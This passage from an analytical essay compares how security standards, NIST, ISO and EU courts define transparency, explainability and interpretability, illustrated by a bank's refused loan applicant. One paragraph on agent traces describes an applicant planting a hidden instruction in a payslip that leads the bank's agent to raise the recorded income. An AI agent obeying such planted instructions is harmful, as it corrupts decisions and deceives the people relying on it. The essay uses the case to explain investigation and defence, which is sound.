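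ETSI's requirements are reasonable for a security standard, and a bank that could not meet them would struggle to investigate an attack. But treating "explicability" and "explainability" as synonyms is risky. A bank could truthfully claim that its loan model complies with a standard on explicability, and a court or an applicant might take this to mean that the bank can give reasons for its refusals.

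### Disclosure and attackers

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses "transparency" to mean disclosure. It published a white paper, *Transparency of AI Systems* (2024), and Müller, Lazar and Heck of the BSI published a shorter version under the same title. Both define transparency as providing information about the whole life cycle of an AI system and about its "ecosystem", which includes the provider, the development process and the supply chain. The information should let all stakeholders assess the system according to their own needs. Stakeholders include people who neither provide nor use the system but are affected by it, such as loan applicants.

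The BSI's requirement differs from ETSI's. If a bank opened its loan system to auditors but published nothing, the system might be open to inspection in ETSI's sense, but most stakeholders would remain uninformed. If the bank instead published a long, accurate description of the system but let no one inspect it, that would fit the BSI's definition better than ETSI's.

Müller and colleagues kept their definition general so that it would apply to many technologies and not need constant revision. The drawback is that a bank cannot work out from the definition alone what to disclose. An applicant might want to know which factors affected the decision, while a company considering buying the model might want to know which country the provider operates from, because that affects data protection and IT security. The BSI's definition covers both kinds of information without giving either priority.

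Müller and colleagues argue that disclosure can improve security. Developers often build on existing models, and a bank that does not know the weaknesses of the model it buys may build them into its own system. Disclosure can also help people recognise faults early and find out who is responsible for them.

But the same information can help attackers. They may find new ways to attack a system from details of its architecture, and they can learn how to make it fail from a list of its limitations. Suppose a bank discloses that its model is unreliable for applicants with less than a year of credit history. Honest applicants with short histories would know to ask for a human review, but fraudsters would also know to create false identities with short histories.

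Disclosure can also mislead. Müller and colleagues use the term "pseudo-transparency" for marketing a system as transparent when it is not. A provider might also give false information and rely on the trust disclosure tends to create, for example by presenting a safety-critical application as harmless. Müller and colleagues suggest an official label with verifiable criteria. ETSI's emphasis on inspection is useful here because published claims are much more valuable when outsiders can check them.

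For sensitive information, the BSI staff recommend a "need-to-know" principle, under which a provider gives stakeholders as much as they need and no more. This makes sense for details that would help someone break into the system. It is harder to apply when a bank refuses an applicant, because someone has to decide what the applicant needs to know, and the bank has an interest in that decision. Telling one applicant that high debts counted against them reveals little that would help an attacker, but someone who submitted thousands of false applications and received exact reasons for each could learn a lot about how the model works.

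ETSI takes a more optimistic approach to the same problem. It borrows Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. By analogy, an AI system should stay secure even when its data and model are public. However, a cipher's key is a small secret that its owner can replace if it is stolen. In an AI system, the model itself may be the valuable secret, and an attacker may be able to build a copy by sending it many queries and using the answers, which is called model extraction. ETSI wants developers to have assurance against such theft, but concedes that methods for providing it are still being developed. It concludes that the right degree of openness depends on the context, and that a system classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act should be fully open at least to its assessors.

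### One heading for different kinds of evidence

ETSI at least separates documents, logs and checks on data. A draft from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, groups much more varied evidence under one heading. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of requirements that developers and auditors can test. OWASP's working draft of 2025 included an appendix, the *AI Security Controls Inventory*, which listed thirteen controls under "Explainability & Transparency". They include:

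- explanations of decisions that people can read
- scores from SHAP and LIME, two feature attribution methods
- counterfactual explanations
- attention maps, which display a model's attention weights
- model cards
- confidence scores
- summaries of the model's reasoning

These items provide different information. A model card describes the whole system, a SHAP score applies to one decision, and a summary of reasoning may be a self-generated rationale. A confidence score indicates the system's level of certainty but gives no reason for its output.

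OWASP's draft glossary defines explainability as an AI system's ability to give reasons that humans can understand, through techniques such as SHAP, LIME, attention maps and counterfactual explanations. The definition includes attention maps without mentioning the doubts about attention that Jacovi and Goldberg described. The glossary has no entry for transparency or interpretability, although it calls feature attribution "an interpretability method".

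Grouping these controls can do harm because some of the requirements do not specify what evidence they need. The draft's chapter on model outputs, *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, has a section meant to ensure that users understand the reasons for decisions. For important decisions, it requires the user interface to display a confidence score or a summary of reasoning. A bank could therefore meet the requirement by telling an applicant that its model was 87% confident, without giving any reasons. If the bank displayed a reasoning summary instead, the section would not require it to check that the summary was faithful. The inventory includes human studies of explanation quality, but these may measure only plausibility.

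OWASP grades its requirements from level 1, for every AI system, to level 3, for systems that need the strongest protection. In this section, level 1 requires developers to remove internal data and system prompts (their standing instructions to a language model) from any explanation that users see, but does not require them to provide explanations. Level 2 requires them to display a confidence score or reasoning summary, and level 3 requires them to log attention maps and feature attributions.

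OWASP's method may make weak requirements of this kind more likely. In the draft's *Preface*, OWASP says it will include only requirements that someone can check objectively by testing, inspection or audit. An auditor can easily check that a reasoning summary appears on the screen, but it is much harder to check that the summary describes what the model did.

The same chapter handles sources far more carefully. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model before the model answers. OWASP requires such a system to tell users which documents it used, and to take this information from the retrieval records instead of letting the model write it. If a bank's assistant cited a lending policy, for example, the citation would have to come from those records, which prevents the model from inventing a source. The records cannot show that the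 policy supports the answer, so OWASP has a stricter requirement at level 3, under which developers must trace each sourced claim to a particular passage and flag unsupported claims.

The draft is less careful about code. In OWASP's appendix on AI-assisted coding, a section on the "explainability and traceability" of code suggestions requires developers to log each prompt and response with the identifier of the resulting code change, so that auditors have a reliable history. It also requires developers to be able to support a suggestion with citations from the model, such as snippets of training data. The log can show that the model suggested the code, but the model's citation of a snippet doesn't show that the snippet influenced the suggestion. Showing that would take training-data attribution.

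OWASP lists twelve chapters and 191 requirements in version 1.0, the current release. The draft had fourteen chapters, the last on human oversight and trust. Eleven of the thirteen controls under "Explainability & Transparency" referred to that last chapter, and version 1.0 has no chapter on human oversight. OWASP also states that the standard is not a governance framework and leaves governance to other documents. The draft is good evidence of how security specialists have used the words, but a bank should not treat its list as OWASP's current requirements.

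### Logs and traces from agents

Security companies increasingly apply "explainability" to AI agents, systems that use a model to choose and carry out a series of actions. A bank's agent might read an applicant's documents, request a credit report, run the scoring model and draft a letter. If something goes wrong, the security team needs to reconstruct these steps.

OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on AI systems, suggests what the logs might contain for use in monitoring. They can record which tools the agent called, with what arguments and under whose identity, and whether a human approved the action. They can also include "reasoning traces", such as the agent's stated plan, its chain of thought or a summary of it.

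These records differ as evidence. Ordinary software can log an agent's request for a credit report when the agent makes it, so the entry can be strong evidence that the request happened. A tamper-evident log can also prove that the model wrote a particular chain of thought, but it can't prove that the reasons in it led to the action.

In the security industry, for example, NHIMG, which sells training on the security of machine identities, argues that after an incident an organisation should be able to trace the model's behaviour back to the prompt, retrieved material, policy or tool call that caused it. NHIMG says an organisation that can't do this has "observability theatre rather than explainability". It would also consider an explanation unreliable if two reviewers could not reach the same conclusion from the same trace.

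A trace of this kind can explain an attack very well. Suppose an applicant uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction to raise the recorded income. The trace might show that the agent opened the payslip and then changed the income field, so the security team would know where to look. To confirm the cause, the team could rerun the agent without the hidden instruction and see whether it still changed the field. Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence, because they might believe the same false rationale.

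A trace is less useful to an applicant the bank has refused. It might show that the agent sent the correct income to the scoring model and received a low score, but not why the score was low. WitnessAI, which sells security software for AI, makes a similar shift from reasons to actions in *Explainable AI in finance*. It covers SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals and acknowledges that credit decisions face the clearest demands for explanation, then argues that generative and agentic AI require a move towards "runtime governance". Controls on a running agent can prevent harm, but an applicant who wants to know what counted against them would still need one of the older methods, or a model simple enough to follow.

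Some in security use the word more broadly. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of 1,534 security and privacy controls, includes an *Explainability* control that calls for understandable explanations of significant agent actions and a way for users to contest the outcome. A list of tool calls might satisfy an engineer, but an applicant would struggle to contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. Shostack + Friends, a security consultancy, promotes a scorecard that gives low marks to unsound or inconsistent explanations, however readable they are. To apply that test to a refusal letter, the bank would need evidence about the model's behaviour from a source other than the letter or the model's output describing itself.

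## Do the NIST and ISO definitions agree?

NIST and ISO roughly agree about transparency but disagree about explainability. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "explainability" for the mechanism that produced a result. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses the word for the important factors behind a result. NIST also gives "interpretability" a meaning that most AI laboratories would not recognise.

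### NIST's three questions

In January 2023 NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part of the framework that describes what makes a system trustworthy, defines each term by the question it can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user.

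Suppose the bank's model gave the refused applicant a score of 31, and the bank lends only to people who score 40 or more. "What happened" is that a particular version of the model gave this application a 31 on a certain day. "How" is the calculation that produced the score. "Why" might be that the applicant's credit history is too short for the bank to judge the risk, and the applicant could apply again after building a longer one.

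The definitions overlap more than these questions do. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, even if they don't know they are doing so. The information can include design decisions, training data, the model's structure, and who made which decisions and when. But a model's structure is also part of how it works, so a bank that published it would also provide some explainability. NIST calls the three characteristics distinct but mutually supporting, which allows for this overlap but doesn't define the boundaries between them.

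### The psychology behind "how" and "why"

The distinction between explainability and interpretability comes from *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report that NIST published in April 2021. The report argues that an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that a developer can improve it, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals so that the user can make a decision. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

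Broniatowski bases this on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store the same information in several forms. The verbatim form keeps the details, such as the exact probability of rain in the next hour, while the gist keeps the essential meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People prefer to decide using the least precise form that still separates their options. They start with distinctions like "some" or "none", move to "more" or "less" if those aren't enough, and use exact numbers only when they have to. Broniatowski treats interpretations as gists and explanations as closer to the verbatim form.

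One of the report's examples is close to the loan case. A model recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a home. To explain this, an analyst could list the model's coefficients, put the applicant's data into the equation and show that the result falls below the threshold. This calculation would not necessarily highlight any one factor. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history, so the applicant knows what to change.

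Most of the evidence Broniatowski cites is about how people read texts, judge risks and use numbers, but two of the studies are about machine learning. In one, a leading explanation method did not make people's answers more accurate, but a more accurate AI system did. In the other, people who used a model with only a few inputs predicted no better than others, and may have been worse at correcting its mistakes because they had too much information. These results support the view that detail alone doesn't help people decide, but none of the evidence can show which meaning belongs to "interpretability" and which to "explainability".

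Using the theory as a standard also creates a problem, since an interpretation can be meaningful without being accurate. According to Broniatowski, people often do not derive meaningful interpretations from mechanistic explanations, because their minds form the two in parallel. An applicant could therefore find "your credit history is too short" meaningful even if the model had rejected them because of their postcode. Regulation B, an American credit rule that Broniatowski quotes, rules out such an explanation by requiring lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but NIST's definition of interpretability has no such condition.

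Broniatowski uses "why" for both interpretation and explanation. The rental example presents interpretability as a way to understand why a model made a decision. But when a model classes a job applicant as "not eligible", Broniatowski looks for the reason in the details of the algorithm, which makes it an explanation. NIST later paired "how" with explainability and "why" with interpretability.

### The draft of October 2021

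Six months after that report, NIST proposed different definitions in its draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021). Under these definitions, transparency makes up for a lack of information, explainability for a lack of technical knowledge, and interpretability for a lack of meaning.

The definition of explainability has changed the most since then. The draft defined it as the user's perception of how the model works, such as what output to expect for a given input. The 2023 framework defines it as a representation of the model's mechanisms. If the bank describes its loan model accurately but most of its loan officers misunderstand the description, the model has an explainability problem under the draft, because the risk arises when people wrongly infer how a model works. Under the framework, the bank has the representation it needs, although NIST advises tailoring such descriptions to the reader's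 role and skill.

The draft definition has the advantage that the bank could test whether the model meets it. The bank could ask loan officers to predict the model's scores for new applications and count how often they were right, which is one of the tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. The framework's definition better suits an engineer who wants to know whether the description is correct, because a user can predict a model's outputs quite well while misunderstanding how it works.

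In the draft, NIST also made transparency a precondition for interpretability, because users need information before they can "connect the dots". It warned that too much information could make a system less interpretable. If a bank sent the applicant every coefficient in its model, the model would be more transparent but possibly less interpretable.

### Laboratories use the word for the mechanism

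Anthropic's interpretability team works on what NIST calls explainability, because it studies what happens inside the network. A refusal letter that tells an applicant what the decision means for them could count as interpretability under NIST's definition, but not as AI laboratories use the term.

This could easily cause a contract dispute. Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a supplier that promises "interpretability". The supplier delivers an analysis of the network's internal components, but the bank's risk managers, who follow NIST, expected something they could tell customers. Each side could cite an established usage of the word.

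### Training data and the reasons for a prediction

In its passage on transparency, NIST says that it can help to keep records of where training data came from (data provenance) and to support the attribution of a system's decisions to subsets of that data (training-data attribution). A bank's provenance records do not by themselves show which subsets of the data its system's decisions should be attributed to.

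NIST puts both the provenance of training data and the attribution of decisions to subsets of that data under transparency, so someone who wants attribution could easily be given provenance instead. "What happened", NIST's question for transparency, seems to be something a log would answer, whereas the influence of training data is closer to "how", its question for explainability. NIST says only that these practices "can assist" with transparency and accountability, so it does not require the bank to do either.

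The passage on interpretability is more of a problem. NIST says that organisations can often address risks to interpretability by communicating "a description of why an AI system made a particular prediction". Suppose the bank gives the refused application to a language model and asks it to write the reason. It writes that the applicant's employment is unstable, and the bank sends this to the applicant. The bank has communicated what looks like a description of why its model refused the loan, but nobody has checked whether employment affected the score. If the applicant was actually refused because of their debts, they might spend a year in a steady job and then be refused again.

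The bank could have edited the employment history in the application and rerun the credit model to see whether the score changed. NIST's sentence does not mention this check.

NIST probably did not mean to accept invented reasons. A false account does not really describe why the model did something, and NIST also refers readers to its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) summarises that document as calling for explanations that are accurate about the system's process. But the accuracy principle is not in the framework itself, and an auditor who turns the framework's sentence into a checklist item may check only whether the bank sent a description.

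NIST was more careful on this point in its 2021 draft. It said that communicating the interpretation *intended by the model's designers* could often address the risk, and added that this "remains an open area of research". It also suggested psychological tests to measure how differently people interpret the same output. A designer can say what a score of 31 is supposed to mean without knowing what caused it in a particular case. In the 2023 version, NIST asks for the cause, which needs more evidence, but drops the caveat and the suggested measurement.

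### ISO's definitions

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express understandably the important factors influencing its results, a definition that ETSI adopted. A note in the standard says that explainability is meant to answer the question "why?" without trying to argue that the result was the best one, whereas NIST assigns that question to interpretability.

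The bank could meet the ISO definition by telling the applicant that high debts and a short credit history lowered the score. It would not have to describe the calculation, as it would for explainability in NIST's framework, or say what the refusal means for the applicant, as it would for interpretability. One clear advantage of ISO's wording is that an important factor must have *influenced* the result, so a letter that gave the applicant's employment history as a reason would fail if the model never used it. However, the definition includes no method for establishing that influence.

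The two bodies are much closer on transparency. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. NIST also calls for "appropriate levels of information", depending on the person's role or knowledge. Both definitions leave much of the decision about what is appropriate to the bank.

In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of TS 6254, on the explainability and interpretability of AI systems. According to ISO/IEC, the document's purpose is to describe methods that can achieve the explainability objectives of different stakeholders, including developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", such as the loan applicant. TS 6254 is a technical specification, which ISO issues when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full international standard is some way off.

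TS 6254 uses "explainability" broadly. It lists both "inherently interpretable components" and "post hoc interpretation" under technical approaches towards explainability, so an interpretable loan model is one way to achieve it, much as in DARPA's programme. NIST treats explainability and interpretability as separate characteristics. TS 6254 also includes "data explanation" among its explainability methods, while NIST discusses training data under transparency.

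The methods in TS 6254 differ greatly in the evidence they can provide. One is ablation, removing part of a system and measuring what changes. Another is "rationale generation as auxiliary output", in which a system produces reasons alongside its result. ISO/IEC put the two in different groups, and they include a clause on evaluating explainability components and an annex on concerns and limitations. But a supplier could use either method and say it had applied one from TS 6254, so a bank that cites the specification should name the method it used and say how it evaluated the result.

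### Policy documents and the revision of NIST's framework

Government policy has similar problems. Nannini and colleagues compared EU, US and UK policy documents from 2018 onwards with research on explainable AI, and found that the documents often relied on coarse notions of explanation and failed to specify what the explanation was for or who should receive it. They worry that companies will therefore choose whichever explanation is easiest to produce, or describe a system vaguely while appearing to comply.

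They make a related criticism of NIST, which had published detailed research on explanation but did not apply it consistently in its framework. In the practical half of the framework, they found explainability under only one item, Measure 2.9, which concerns evaluation. NIST's removal of the caveat between 2021 and 2023 supports their criticism. Nannini and colleagues also report that the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, three months before NIST's framework, called for valid explanations suited to their purpose, their audience and the level of risk.

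Their review is a qualitative reading of documents as they stood in early 2023, some of which were drafts that later changed. They recommend precise definitions, but they define interpretability as a person's ability to understand how a system's inputs relate to its outputs, which matches neither NIST's definition nor the laboratories'.

NIST could still fix its wording, since its website says it is revising version 1.0 of the *AI Risk Management Framework*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government asked NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns the three definitions. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which will supplement the framework rather than replace it. NIST has not yet published a revised version, so the 2023 definitions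 are still current.

### One refusal under each definition

The table shows what the bank could offer under each definition for the applicant who scored 31, assuming that debts and a short credit history actually lowered the score.

| Definition | What the bank could offer |
|---|---|
| NIST report, April 2021: explanation | The model's coefficients, the applicant's data and the calculation that gives 31 |
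| NIST report, April 2021: interpretation | "Your credit history is too short for us to judge the risk. You could apply again after building one." |
| NIST draft, October 2021: transparency | Information about the training data, the model, its intended use and who made which decisions |
| NIST draft, October 2021: explainability | A description that lets a loan officer correctly expect a low score for an application like this one |
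| NIST draft, October 2021: interpretability | A statement that lets the applicant judge whether the model did its job, and what the refusal means for their next decision |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022: transparency | Appropriate information for each stakeholder, such as test results for the regulator and a plain description of the system for the applicant |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022: explainability | "Your debts and your short credit history lowered your score." |
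| NIST framework, 2023: transparency | The model version, the data it used, the score of 31, the cut-off of 40 and who set it |
| NIST framework, 2023: explainability | A description of how the model turns an application into a score, adapted to the reader |
| NIST framework, 2023: interpretability | A description of why the model gave a low score and what this means for the applicant |

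## Does EU data protection law give a right to an explanation, and of what?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data, gives the refused applicant rights against the bank, which NIST's and ISO's definitions do not. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have a right to an explanation when an automated system alone makes an important decision about them. The ruling settled part of a dispute that academics began in 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect. They disagreed partly about the law and partly because they meant different things by "explanation".

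### Four articles and a recital

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to inform people when it obtains their data, whether from them or from someone else. If it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person. Article 15 lets people request the same information later. A bank whose model makes such decisions must therefore give every applicant this information before the model scores them, and a refused applicant can request it again afterwards.

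Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as a bank's automatic refusal of an online credit application. The bank may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the applicant to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. Article 22(3), which sets these minimum safeguards, does not include an explanation among them.

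Recital 71 does say that the safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which the legislators give their reasons. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. Courts still use them to interpret unclear articles. The applicant can't win a case on Recital 71 alone, but can cite it to support an interpretation of one of the articles.

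### The academic dispute

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They argued that an adequate explanation would at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that people could find out which inputs matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. These questions are about how the model behaves in general, although the right they described concerned individual decisions.

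Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system functions from explaining a specific decision, roughly the difference between a global and a local explanation. They also pointed out that an explanation given before a decision is made can only cover how the system functions.

They then looked for a right to have a specific decision explained, and found no binding one. Article 22(3) doesn't mention explanation, and they thought legislators had left it out on purpose, because the European Parliament's 2014 draft put it in the article and the final law has it only in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply before the decision. Article 15 can apply afterwards, but it uses the same words as the other two, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They concluded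 that the GDPR gives only a "right to be informed" about the system, and they recommended adding a right to explanation to Article 22.

Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed, arguing in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that Articles 13 to 15 do provide a right to explanation, whether or not the GDPR calls it that. In their view, the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and should at least help that person use their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated so neatly from explaining a decision. A model normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so anyone who fully understands the model and knows the inputs can work out why it decided as it did. An applicant could do this for a scorecard with five inputs, but for a large neural network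 they could only carry out the calculation as a computer would.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that a right to an explanation would help much even if it existed. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", because people who receive explanations often lack the time, money or expertise to use them. They placed more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as certification schemes and the duties to assess the impact of risky processing in advance and to design systems with data protection in mind.

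The main legal disagreement was over whether Article 15 entitles people to the reasons for a decision an organisation has already made. Lawyers could also disagree about Article 22(3), since the words "at least" leave its list of safeguards open and a court might use Recital 71 to add to it. But much of the argument was about what to call an "explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi accepted that an organisation must provide meaningful information about its model's logic, which Selbst and Powles called an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman's minimum explanation also seems to be mostly information about the system. Edwards and Veale raised a practical objection that a court cannot resolve by interpreting the GDPR.

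### Counterfactuals as a way round the dispute

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell soon proposed counterfactual explanations, which companies could give people regardless of what the law required (*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, 2017). In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

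Their method looks for the smallest change that would be enough. It searches for an altered application, x′, that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The squared term is large when the altered application misses that score. The distance d between the two applications is the sum of the changes in each input, with each change divided by the amount that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation). λ sets how much missing the score matters compared with changing the application, and the search raises λ until the altered application comes close enough to the score.

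Suppose the applicant who scored 31 could reach the bank's cut-off of 40 either by owing €4,000 less or by earning €9,000 more. If debts typically vary by €8,000 and incomes by €6,000, dividing each change by the typical variation gives distances of 0.5 and 1.5, so the method would tell the applicant about the debts. The bank would not have to disclose how its model works, which protects its trade secrets. However, the "smallest" change depends on how the bank measures distance, and it may not be the easiest one for the applicant to make.

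### SCHUFA: who has to explain a score

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and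 OQ went to court.

Under SCHUFA's argument, only the lender made a decision, so SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information about automated decisions that Article 15 requires. The lender might owe it to her, but generally wouldn't have it, because it had received only a score. To avoid this gap, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly, citing Recital 71 in support. It also relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse consumers whose scores are too low. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

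Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies, even if the person being scored doesn't object. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring created an exception, which the German court seriously doubted.

The ruling matters for any bank that buys credit scores, because applicants can now question the agency that calculated them. It matters less if a loan officer considers the score alongside other evidence and often departs from it, because the score may then not count as a decision. The Court did not decide what SCHUFA had to explain. Its list of minimum safeguards for automated decisions that national law authorises included human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to challenge the decision, but not the explanation that appears next to them in Recital 71.

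### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the next case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

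In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency because telling CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" was not enough for her to understand her score. The agency sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it thought the agency had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which noticed that the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

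The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

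The Court of Justice began with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which differs between translations. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian, and "important" in Spanish and Polish. The Court decided that all these meanings apply together. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word that means "procedure" and the Polish version one that means "principles", and the Court adopted both meanings.

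The Court then reasoned that people need the information mainly to express a view on an automated decision and contest it, as Article 22(3) allows, and that they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It also pointed to Recital 71. It agreed with *Opinion of Advocate General* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the independent adviser's opinion on the case, that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation". This right covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. The agency has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form.

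### Why the formula is not enough

The Court held that sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise or easy enough to understand. It also said that an organisation must explain a decision even if the processing was complex. A bank that uses a neural network to assess credit therefore can't just send the applicant the network's weights, and it can't refuse to explain its decision on the ground that nobody could understand them.

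The bank's explanation has to be short and clear, but it also has to describe what the model actually did, and Rudin objected that a simplified account of a black box must be wrong somewhere. The Court did not discuss this difficulty, but it suggested an answer that partly avoids it. It said that in a profiling case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the bank to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The bank can check such a statement by rerunning the model with the changed data, so the statement can be true even if nobody understands the model.

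The Court's suggestion closely resembles the proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Their method can produce a single counterfactual, such as "with €4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan", but the Court's phrase "the extent to which" seems to cover more, perhaps including changes that would have made little difference. The Court said only what the Vienna court *could* accept, and did not say that counterfactuals are always required or always enough.

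In CK's case, if the agency had to say what would have happened with a different date of birth, address or sex, CK might learn that she had grounds to complain of discrimination. She might not learn this if the agency could choose which changes to report.

### Checking the explanation

The Vienna court had worried that companies could send false information if nobody could check it. The words "actually applied" mean that a false explanation does not satisfy Article 15, however clear it is. The Court also said that the agency had to explain the difference if it had produced two inconsistent results for CK.

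But the Court did not give CK a right to the expert's list of comparison scores, or to any other means of checking the company's account of the scoring herself. She has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct, but this would only help her find errors in the data, such as a wrong date of birth. To have the company's account checked, she would probably have to rely on a court or on the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the company.

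If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The company can't withhold the information just by calling it secret, as SCHUFA had tried to do. National law can't decide the outcome in advance either, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

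### Which kind of answer the Court wants

The Court's ruling is mostly about inputs. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and the procedure and principles by which it used them. It is less clear whether they must also be told how much each input mattered, because the Vienna court asked specifically about each input's influence on the score and the Court of Justice answered only in general terms. A feature attribution might help meet the requirement, but a chart of raw numbers would probably fail for the same reason as a formula.

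The Court suggested that a counterfactual may be enough. Documentation would help describe the procedure but would not explain the result in CK's case. A log would not count as an explanation, but a bank without one would struggle to show which procedure it had applied. The Court was clearest that disclosing the computation inside the model is not enough on its own.

The Court did not require an explanation of how particular training data influenced the score. It also did not consider explanations that a model generates for its own output, but its wording suggests that even a readable one would not be enough if it named a factor that played no part in the score.

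The ruling favours Selbst and Powles on the legal question. Article 15 covers the result in an individual case. Like them, the Court judged the information by whether people could use it to exercise their rights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, but the applicant can now get one under Article 15.

The two cases also lend support to Edwards and Veale. OQ complained to the authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. CK won in Austria's Federal Administrative Court in October 2019 but was still waiting for an explanation in February 2025. Few people would spend more than five years disputing a €10 phone contract. Companies may now explain their decisions without a lawsuit because CK pursued her case, but someone who suspects that an explanation is false could face a similar wait.

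### A broader right for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU should have another right to an explanation under the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). Member states must pass their own laws to implement the directive, so the exact wording of the right depends on the country. They had until 20 November 2025 to adopt these laws and had to apply them a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a financial regulation blog.

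Under Article 18 of the directive, consumers can ask the lender for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of how it assessed their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Consumers can also give their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses someone credit must tell them without delay, and say if it used automated processing and how they can contest the outcome.

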